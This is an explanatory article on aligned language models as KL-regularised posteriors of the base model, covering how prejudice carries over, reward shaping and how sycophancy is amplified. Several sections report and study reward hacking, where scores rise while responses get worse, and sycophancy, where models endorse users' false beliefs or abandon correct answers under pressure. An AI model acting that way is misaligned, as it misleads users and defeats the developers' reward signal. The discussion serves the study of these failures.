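# Aligned language models as posteriors: what they inherit from the base model

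## What does it mean to define an aligned model as a posterior?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to texts. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y, and these probabilities sum to one. The user receives a response drawn at random from this distribution, written π(y|x). The model generates the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For most purposes, we can treat the whole response as one item with one probability.

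Developers pretrain such a program by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting program writes fluently and can answer questions on almost any subject, but it also reproduces undesirable traits of the text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists several, including offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty. Alignment, in the narrow sense used in this literature, means changing the program's distribution so that the responses people prefer become more probable.

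Several of the main alignment methods look quite different in code but aim at the same distribution. This is the model's distribution before alignment, with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's quality. It has the form of a Bayesian posterior, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence. The prior here is the base model's distribution, π0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both give the usual choice of π0 as the supervised fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained model trained further on example answers. In practice, π0 is seldom the raw pretrained network.

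### Reward alone

The reward r(x,y) is a number representing the quality of response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The standard assumption is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards, so only the difference between rewards for the same prompt is meaningful. For mathematics or code, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

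Suppose a developer looks only for the distribution over responses with the highest expected reward. Expected reward is the average of the responses' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest reward. The best distribution therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or divides it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a faulty reward, because it would happen even if the search tried every response and the reward were perfect. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training on reward made models less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

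Maximising the score is a bigger problem when the reward model is faulty. The highest-scoring text may well be one that the reward model has scored too highly, and a model trained to maximise the score will drift towards it.

### The penalty and the formula

The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)],

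where the sum runs over all responses and natural logarithms give the result in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, which will matter later. Restricting the base model to some class of responses that it already produces half the time costs log 2, about 0.7 nats. Restricting it to a class that it produces once in a thousand draws costs log 1000, about 6.9. Rare things are dear, though the price rises only with the logarithm of their rarity.

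With a coefficient β > 0 that sets the price of each nat, the objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0).

Finding the distribution that maximises J takes only a few lines. First put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · [log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket is the logarithm of a single ratio, π(y|x) divided by π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). That denominator is nearly a probability distribution. It fails only in that it sums to some number other than one, so call the sum Z(x) and divide by it:

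π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Putting Z(x)·π*(y|x) in place of the denominator gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, while Zhao derives the same formula by setting derivatives to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole trajectories, the sequences of states that an agent passes through, and notes that the result was known from earlier work on control as inference.

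To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks whether a certain mushroom is safe to eat. The base model gives one of three answers: a confident guess (A, reward 0), a cautious reply (B, reward 1), or a cautious reply that also explains how to recognise the poisonous look-alike (C, reward 2).

| Target | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
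| β = 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 |

At β = 1 the best answer is still rare because the base model hardly ever gave it, but at β = 0.25 it dominates. A large β keeps the target near the base model, and the target approaches the collapsed distribution as β shrinks towards zero. Some papers use the inverse of β instead.

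The formula requires Z(x) to be finite. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) ensures this by assuming that rewards have an upper bound. The condition matters because, if very high rewards are not rare enough under the base model, a few responses with extreme rewards can account for most of Z(x), and therefore most of the posterior probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

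### Evidence, or a weight somebody chose

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over texts, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the base model updated on that evidence. This is literally true, for example, when r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive, and π* is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

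A yes/no rule is simpler. If a dialogue system must never curse, let b(y) be 1 for a text without curses and 0 for a text with one. The target π0(y)·b(y)/Z gives cursing texts probability zero and leaves the others in their old proportions. This is ordinary conditioning on an event, and it fits the general formula with a reward of 0 for acceptable texts and minus infinity for the rest. In the mushroom example, a filter that removes the confident guess leaves B at about 97 per cent and C at 3. Because both pass, the filter cannot raise the better answer's probability relative to the other.

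Most rewards are neither filters nor log-probabilities. A reward model's score is fitted to comparisons, its zero is arbitrary for each prompt, and nobody has observed an event whose probability is exp(r/β). If the reward has an upper bound, one can stipulate such an event by subtracting the maximum, so that the exponential never exceeds one, and defining the result as the probability that the response is "optimal". The appendix of Korbak and colleagues does much the same by assuming negative rewards. Fan calls the factor exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

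Statisticians outside machine learning have argued over this kind of update for years. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) proposed that a loss function could replace the likelihood and still yield a valid update of beliefs. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) give a stricter condition. By their theorem, the result is a Bayesian belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that does not depend on the hypothesis. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, which is a randomized decision rule chosen because it balances loss against departure from a default.

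The stricter account seems right for language models because lowering β makes the update more confident without adding evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability model determines how much the evidence counts, but here a developer sets that weight by choosing β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises exp(r) to the tenth power, as if ten independent witnesses had reported the same thing, although there is still only one reward model.

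McAlinn and Takanashi also give a justification that doesn't require pretending something was observed. If a prompt contains two unrelated questions, which the base model answers independently and whose rewards add up, it is reasonable to require that the best distribution over answers to one question not depend on the other. Within a broad family of penalties, only KL divergence, up to a scale factor, meets this requirement in general. They also show that a decision-maker who ranks random rules by expected utility alone never gains by randomising, which is distribution collapse in economic terms. So a posterior with any spread expresses a preference for staying near the default, over and above the reward, and that preference comes from the developer, not from Bayes' rule.

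Korbak and colleagues conceded that their view gave little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also conceded that it did not explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022.

That second gap has since narrowed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) showed that a square-root law is an upper limit on the gain in reward when the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, then found the exact gain, which follows from the posterior formula in two steps. Taking logarithms gives r = β·log(π*/π0) + β·log Z. Averaging this under π*, and subtracting its average under π0, leaves

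gain in reward = β · [KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)].

The square-root law still holds as a special case, although they present the result as a refutation of it. If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ·√(2·KL) exactly. Why the law should hold during training remains unexplained, since a half-trained model need not be a posterior for any β.

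### Choosing a target and reaching it

The Bayesian reading may be most useful for separating the choice of a target distribution from the task of sampling from it, exactly or approximately. Korbak and colleagues call these two parts of alignment modelling and inference, while Fan calls them "posterior design" and "projection". Usually no setting of the network's weights reproduces the target exactly, so some gap between the model and the target is normal.

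Defining the target and approximating it can fail separately. A target error is a flaw in the posterior itself, so it would remain even if the method reached π* perfectly. It can come from the reward, the base model or a poor choice of β. An approximation error arises when the method misses π*. For example, an assistant may flatter its users because the human raters liked flattery, or because the base model flattered and the reward didn't depend on it. In both cases the posterior flatters too, so the error is in the target. If the posterior would flatter only now and then but the trained model does so in every reply, training has overshot the target, which is an approximation error.

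A flawed target and a poor approximation to it need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. A better optimiser brings the model closer to π*, which is no improvement when π* is bad. Monteiro Paes and colleagues study both problems in one framework. On the target, they prove that an inaccurate reward does more harm as its errors grow and as β falls. On the approximation, they measure how far two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fall short of the highest reward attainable at a given divergence.

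Three methods can approximate the target. The first, KL-regularised reinforcement learning, samples responses from the model being trained, scores them, and adjusts the weights to increase J. By the identity above, every increase in J is a decrease in KL(π‖π*), so the procedure is a form of variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to an intractable posterior. With a learned reward model, this procedure is the final stage of RLHF.

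Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the base model's. It then fits that ratio directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it needs no separate reward model.

Inference-time conditioning selects among the model's samples without changing its weights. The simplest version discards responses until it draws an acceptable one, which samples exactly from the yes/no posterior. Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. These methods require extra computation for every query instead of during training.

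These routes share a target, but the models they produce may not match it. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit, because the maximiser of its objective is a posterior. The second is a much stronger hypothesis, which needs to be tested experimentally, that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditioned base models.

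### Why stay close to web text?

If the developer has to supply the preference for the base model, that choice needs reasons, and some of them are practical. A reward is a single number for a whole response, which is too little information to teach grammar or geography, so the model has to get both from the prior. The reward model would also score unreliably the strange strings that an unrestrained optimiser would find. Zhao points out that the penalty keeps responses in the region covered by the reward model's training data, so the reward model only has to score fairly ordinary text.

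Korbak's thesis also argues that staying near the human prior is safer than relying on the reward alone, because nobody will ever be certain of having the right reward. Internet text contains prejudice and error, but it also holds a great deal of implicit information about what people want, and a system that stays near it is more likely to act in ways that humans can follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further and calls conditioning the safest known way to draw human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities out of large language models, provided the conditioning leads the model to predict humans rather than, say, malign AI systems.

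Many people accept the algebra but reject this argument. They think the best action is hardly ever random, and that a developer who wants ten different drafts should reward variety directly, since nothing makes web text the right measure of it. On this view, the penalty is useful for keeping the model exploring and for slowing the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up, but it has no deeper justification. Defenders reply that this assumes rewards good enough to optimise hard. They doubt such rewards will ever exist for a demand like "tell the truth", where raters often cannot check the answer, and without them closeness to existing text is one of the few protections left.

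Much of the disagreement is about what the system is for. Someone who wants a decision-maker can treat pretraining as a means to that end, while someone who wants a model of human knowledge to query has reason to value the pretrained distribution itself. Some of the disagreement also depends on the task. When a checker can verify the answer, the main reason to use the prior is convenience. The case for the prior is much stronger when the reward is a guess about what raters would approve of.

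The prior may protect less than it seems to, even when the base model predicts trusted people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor must give some probability to acts those people would never commit. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability, and the KL penalty may be small because it depends on the logarithm of the increase. They prove that for an idealised predictor, some policies achieve nearly maximal reward at a modest KL divergence, however safe the people it imitates. When they fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, they described the outcome as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". They judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the failure in its exact form.

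Their simplest observation does not depend on reinforcement learning. If the trusted people never perform some act and the base model performs it once in a million responses, an aligned model identical to the base model incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the people is infinite. This is because the penalty measures only distance from the base model, faults included. Every probability in the posterior has π0(y|x) as a factor, which preserves grammar and general knowledge along with whatever else pretraining left behind. This raises the question of what happens to a prejudice that affects a third of the base model's answers, or to a threat that appears once in a million.

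## What does reweighting leave unchanged?

The posterior formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities and rescales them, so we can work out in a few lines of algebra which changes to the distribution it cannot make.

### Zeros, odds and ties

If the base model gives a response zero probability, the posterior does too, however large the reward. Reweighting multiplies the base model's probability by exp(r/β), which is finite for any finite reward, and zero times a finite number is zero. The same is true of any Bayesian prior, which is why the statistician Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, even astronauts who came back with samples could not change your mind.

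Reweighting also cannot rule out a response that the base model could produce, which matters for safety. The factor exp(r/β) is greater than zero for every finite reward, so a response with some prior probability always keeps some. Only a reward of minus infinity, which a yes/no filter in effect gives to every response it rejects, removes a response.

Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero. The last step of the network gives every token a positive probability, so any string of tokens has some chance of appearing, however small. Reweighting can raise that chance only by a limited factor, as Kang (2026) shows in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. If every reward lies between −B and B, then exp(r/β) lies between exp(−B/β) and exp(B/β), and so does Z(x), which is an average of such factors. The posterior probability of a response is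 its prior probability times exp(r/β)/Z(x), so it is at least exp(−2B/β) and at most exp(2B/β) times the prior. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.5, no response can become more than about 55 times as probable as it was. This limit will matter for abilities that the base model hardly ever shows.

Now take two responses, a and b, that both have some prior probability, and divide one posterior probability by the other. Z(x) appears in both and cancels:

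π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = [π0(a|x)/π0(b|x)] · exp([r(x,a) − r(x,b)]/β).

The posterior odds between two responses to a prompt are their prior odds times a factor that depends only on β and the difference in their rewards, so other responses don't affect them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

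If the two rewards are equal, the exponent is zero, so the factor is one and the odds are the same as in the prior. This doesn't depend on β, so a developer who lowers β to make the reward count for more doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded responses. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation where one correct answer was 15 times as probable as another both before and after training. They were concerned with the loss of correct but unusual answers, but the same algebra applies to bias.

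### A stereotype that costs nothing

For example, a base model might give one of four responses to a prompt: a plain correct answer, an equally correct answer that includes a stereotype, a rude answer, or a harmful one. The raters whose judgements trained the reward model cared about correctness and did not notice the stereotype, so both correct answers get a reward of 1. The rude answer gets 0 and the harmful one gets −3. The calculation for β = 0.5 is as follows.

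| Response | Prior | Reward | exp(r/β) | Prior × factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answer | 0.50 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.695 | 0.606 |
| Correct answer with a stereotype | 0.30 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.217 | 0.363 |
| Rude answer | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.031 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | −3 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.000004 |

The answers improve on the measured criteria. The mean reward rises from 0.77 to 0.97, rude answers fall from 19 per cent to 3, and the harmful answer falls from one in a hundred to about one in 250,000. But the stereotype rises from 30 per cent to 36, because the probability lost by the rude and harmful answers goes to the two correct answers in their old proportion of five to three. A smaller β would remove most of the remaining rudeness and bring the stereotype closer to its ceiling of 37.5 per cent (0.30/0.80).

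This is a target error, and changing the reward would help a lot. If raters had deducted half a point for the stereotype, its posterior probability would have been about 17 per cent.

Korbak and colleagues present the same property as an advantage, because it preserves the model's fluency and variety. Both descriptions are right, because among equally rewarded responses the prior preserves prejudice as well as ordinary phrasing and sensible choices of example. The formula can separate these only through the reward, which reflects only the differences that somebody thought to score.

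### How much reward outweighs a biased prior?

The base model's bias can persist even when the reward favours the less biased response. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example based on research in which users perceived most leading language models as left-leaning. Their hypothetical base model answers a political prompt with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. At β = 1, the odds against the neutral response fall from 9 to 9/e, or about 3.3. The aligned model therefore gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time and the neutral one 23% of the time, even though the reward matches the user's preferences exactly.

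The two responses become equally likely when the reward factor cancels the prior odds of nine to one. This requires a reward difference of β·ln 9, or about 2.2 at β = 1. Making the neutral response nine times as likely as the other requires twice that difference, about 4.4. The required difference grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so a reward with a large enough scale can outweigh even a very lopsided prior.

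Under the usual preference model, a reward difference of 1 means that raters choose the neutral response 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2.2 means that they choose it 90 per cent of the time. At β = 1, it therefore takes a nine-to-one majority of raters just to cancel a nine-to-one habit in the base model. If only 73 per cent of raters prefer the neutral response, the aligned model will still favour the habitual one.

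One can also fix the rewards and solve for the β at which the preference switches. GX-Chen and colleagues did this for two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The better answer was rarer, and the log prior probabilities differed by 1.9, so the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.9, about 0.13. In their simulation, the trained model favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10.

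### Exaggerating the reward

Lowering β strengthens every reward difference, including the mistaken ones. Wang and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. If the developer reports rewards of 0 and 3 in the political example, in place of the true 1 and 2, the neutral response's probability rises to 0.69 and the user's average utility rises from 1.23 to 1.69. With only two responses, this is the same as dividing β by three, but with more, changing the reward can produce response distributions that no single β can.

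They treat the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes the best reply. The leader supplies the reward model, and the follower's reply is the posterior for that reward. The leader wants to maximize the average of the user's true utility, u, and may supply any reward between 0 and a bound B. Without the bound, the leader would do best by sending the reward of the user's favourite response to infinity, and the distribution would collapse onto that response.

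The optimal reward turns out to be very crude. It gives B to every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. To see why, raise the supplied reward of one response slightly. Its probability goes up, and the probabilities of all the others go down in proportion, so the user's average utility ū changes at the rate

(1/β) · π*(y|x) · [u(x,y) − ū].

This is positive for a response that is better than the current average and negative for one that is worse. The leader can therefore gain by raising the reward of any better-than-average response that is below B, or by lowering the reward of any worse-than-average response that is above 0. At the optimum, every reward is either 0 or B, and the threshold equals the average utility under the resulting posterior. Exactly one threshold satisfies this condition, and a simple search can estimate it from a sample of the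 base model's responses.

The threshold depends on the prior as well as on the user's tastes. Rewarding only the best response works poorly if the base model almost never gives it. In a five-response example with B = 2 and β = 1, this yields an average utility of 1.06. A smoothed version of the threshold reward, which also boosts good responses that the base model gives often, yields 1.39.

When applied to the earlier four responses, the threshold reward no longer separates the rude answer from the harmful one. The two correct answers are above the threshold and the other two are below it, so the rude and harmful answers return to their prior odds of 19 to 1. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, the harmful answer appears about once in 600 draws, compared with once in 250,000 under the original reward, which had four times the range. Widening the range to B = 4 brings the rate back to about once in 250,000.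 The stereotype keeps its three-eighths share of the correct answers whatever B is, because shaping only amplifies preferences already in the reward, and the reward has no preference between the correct answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the smoothed version on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with two public datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and SHP. They steered the choice of tokens during generation without changing the models' weights. One method, ARGS, uses the reward model to score the most likely next tokens directly. The other, controlled decoding, trains a small network to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. They tuned β for the original reward and kept that value for the shaped one, so the choice of β did not favour shaping. The last column shows the share of 300 prompts for which GPT-4 judged the shaped method's response at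 least as good as the unshaped method's.

| Model, data and method | Reward, base model | Reward, original | Reward, shaped | Win or tie against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
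| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

Shaping raised the reward in all six comparisons, with little change in diversity or coherence. Its win-or-tie rate averaged 67 per cent, and was about the same against two simpler ways of rescaling the reward (70 and 67 per cent). These rates overstate shaping's advantage because ties count as successes. Two equally good methods that tied on a third of the prompts would each score 67 per cent.

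A better check is to score the responses with a reward model that played no part in generating them. The shaped method still scored higher in three such tests, though by only 0.06 points in one. Two of the reward models ranked 40 per cent of response pairs in opposite orders and agreed on the best response for only a fifth of the prompts, so it is hard to say which one represents the "true utility" the leader should maximise.

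These experiments test the theorem only loosely. The decoding methods pick the highest-scoring token at each step, whereas the theorem assumes responses drawn at random from the posterior. For numerical stability, the code also caps exp(B/β) at 2 when it computes the threshold, although the theoretical value can be far larger. The datasets concern general helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiments don't test the political bias that motivated the work, which appears only as a worked example.

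Exaggeration can lead to reward hacking, where responses score higher with the reward model but become worse for the reader. Wang and colleagues produced it in ARGS by lowering β from 2 to 0.5 with no bound on the reward. The scores kept rising, but the win-or-tie rate against the unaligned base model, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40 per cent. Capping each token's reward at 5 or at 2 lowered the scores but improved GPT-4's verdicts at the lower values of β, and with the cap at 2 the hacking did not appear.

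That is decent evidence for a bound, and better than the accompanying theorem, which limits the KL divergence to T·B/β nats for a response of T tokens. For 128 tokens, with B = 10 and β = 2, the limit is 640 nats, which permits almost anything. A bound also applies equally to real preferences and errors, so a bad response that the reward model overrates enough to lift over the threshold still receives the full B.

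### From the posterior to a trained model

The algebra above describes the exact posterior, which a trained network may not match. An update that makes one response more likely usually affects similar responses too, so training can change the relative odds of two responses with the same reward.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, compared the formula with real training in a setting small enough to measure every probability by repeated sampling. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step from a short list, with eight safety tests in one task and twelve stages of a physics problem in the other. The changes that the formula predicted from the initial probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. But the β that fitted the data was 3.0 times the nominal value in one task and 3.5 times in the other, which means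 that training moved the model much less than the formula predicts at the nominal β.

Their procedure also changed the prior after each of eight rounds of training, by making the latest model the new reference for the KL penalty. If every round reached its posterior exactly, the exponents would add up, and eight rounds at β would equal a single round at β/8 from the original model. A developer can therefore keep the same penalty in every round and still end up with a model far from the original. Responses with equal rewards would keep their original odds relative to each other after every round.

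The results also compare only responses to the same prompt, so they don't determine how often a stereotype appears across all the prompts that users send. A stereotyped correct answer can gain much more probability on a prompt where the base model is often rude than on one where it is nearly always polite. The equal-reward result applies to single responses and doesn't directly extend to a trait that many responses share. If stereotyped answers tend to be more confident, and raters like confidence, those answers will gain probability relative to the others as a group, even if no rater rewards a stereotype.

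## When does reweighting make a flaw more common?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a formula for how reweighting changes the frequency of a trait that many responses share, such as flattery or false confidence. They use it to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, but the formula holds for any trait scored within fixed limits.

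### The covariance formula

Let g(x,y) be the score for the trait, for example 1 if a response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Write w for the weight exp(r(x,y)/β), and E₀ for an average over the base model's responses. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse, so their weight is exp(βr).) Z is then the average weight, E₀[w], and the average of g under the posterior is E₀[g·w]/Z. Subtracting the base model's average gives

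E_π*[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g·w] − E₀[g]·E₀[w]) / Z = Cov₀(g, w) / Z.

The covariance is positive, and the trait becomes more common, when the base model's responses with more of the trait tend to have higher weights.

For a yes/no trait the formula becomes a comparison of two averages. Suppose a share p of the base model's responses has the trait, with average weight m₁, and the others have average weight m₀. Then Z = p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀, the posterior share is p·m₁/Z, and

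change in share = p·(1−p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Put another way, reweighting multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀.

The factor p·(1−p) is zero when the base model never shows the trait or always does. If it never does, there are no responses with the trait to reweight. If it always does, any probability taken from one flattering response goes to another. Shapira and colleagues say that amplification is also effectively eliminated when the base model is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion, because p·(1−p) is then close to zero. That claim is too strong when β is small. For example, if one response in a thousand has the trait and m₁ is ten thousand times m₀, the posterior share is 91 per cent.

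A rare trait does at least grow slowly at the start of training. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic by rewarding agreement. The model strongly tended to disagree at first, and after 750 steps this had only begun to change. The algorithm compared four responses at a time, so it could not reinforce agreement when all four disagreed.

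When β is large, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in share is roughly

p·(1−p)·(mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it) / β.

Under weak pressure, then, comparing mean rewards is enough. Shapira and colleagues give a related result that is exact at any strength. As 1/β increases, the average of g changes at the rate Cov_π*(g, r), the covariance under the posterior at the current β. Mean rewards still determine whether the average of g rises or falls with the next small increase in 1/β, but they are now taken over the reweighted responses and can differ greatly from the means in the base model.

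### A flaw that shrinks and then takes over

Suppose 20 per cent of a base model's responses have some flaw. The reward model gives 5 to one in twenty of the flawed responses and 0 to the others, so the mean reward for flawed responses is 0.25. Every response without the flaw scores 0.5. Going by mean reward, reweighting should make the flaw rarer.

| β | Average weight with the flaw | Average weight without it | Share with the flaw |
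|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 23.3% |
| 1 | 8.37 | 1.65 | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 1,102 | 2.72 | 99.0% |

The flaw does become rarer at first. But the exponential weighting increases the relative share of the few flawed responses that score 5, and by β = 6.7 they have grown from 5 to 10 per cent of the flawed group. The group's mean reward is then 0.5, the same as that of the other responses, and lowering β further makes the flaw more common. Its share returns to 20 per cent when β is about 3.6. At β = 0.5, the flawed responses that score 5 make up nearly the whole distribution, although they were only 1 per cent of the base model's output.

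A developer who checked this model at β = 10 would see a small improvement and might well expect stronger reweighting to produce a larger one. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen: a trait with the higher mean reward can become more common under weak reweighting and disappear under strong reweighting, because a few responses without it score extremely well.

### Testing the formula on sycophancy

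Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement by taking factual questions from public benchmarks and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts the user proposed an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 64 responses with the model told to support the user and 64 with it told to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

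On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher mean reward, which is called positive tilt. It was slightly more common with the challenges than with the suggestions. Three reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave similar figures, so using a larger reward model didn't make positive tilt less common.

The figure is probably less exact than it looks. The two instructions also change the style of the responses, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer, so rewarding agreement there is not a flaw.

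They next tested whether tilt predicts behaviour by dividing the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applying best-of-N to a different model. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with positive tilt and fell on the others. Some agreement was expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the responses. The result is still informative because the tilt was measured on responses that other models were instructed to write, and because a difference in means can mislead when the tails differ, as in the example above.

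A model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the supervised model it started from. That comparison pools all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether tilt predicts PPO's effect on each prompt. If PPO had reached its posterior, a minority of prompts with positive tilt could raise the overall rate only if the increases on those prompts added up to more than the decreases on the rest.

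Sycophancy has increased in some other models and decreased in others, as one would expect if the direction depends on the training signal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that it rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, which developers made by training Mistral-7B with DPO. It fell about tenfold from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which share their pretrained weights but differ in later training. When the researchers ran DPO on 1,000 preference pairs chosen to discourage sycophancy, the rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent in one small model and from 52 to 28 per cent in another.

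Reweighting can't account for all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely objected to an answer, the pretrained models mostly kept it, while the released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers. This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The later DPO stage reduced it in the Tülu-3 family, but in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

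Yao and colleagues conclude that this behaviour does not amplify anything the pretrained models do. That is compatible with the covariance formula, since π0 is usually the fine-tuned model. The formula can describe how preference training strengthens or weakens the behaviour, but supervised fine-tuning had to introduce it first.

### How raters create the tilt

Reward models get their scores from comparisons, so a tilt towards agreement can start with the raters. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response bear on it directly. Under the usual preference model, the difference between the two rewards is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, averaging over all such pairs gives

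mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses = average log-odds in favour of agreement.

The average log-odds of choosing agreement can be negative even when raters choose it most of the time. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where that response is absurd. They then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences for it in the other nine.

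Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, tilt should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the bias in three sets of human comparisons. An automatic grader rated how much each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table shows how often raters preferred the more validating response minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

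| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
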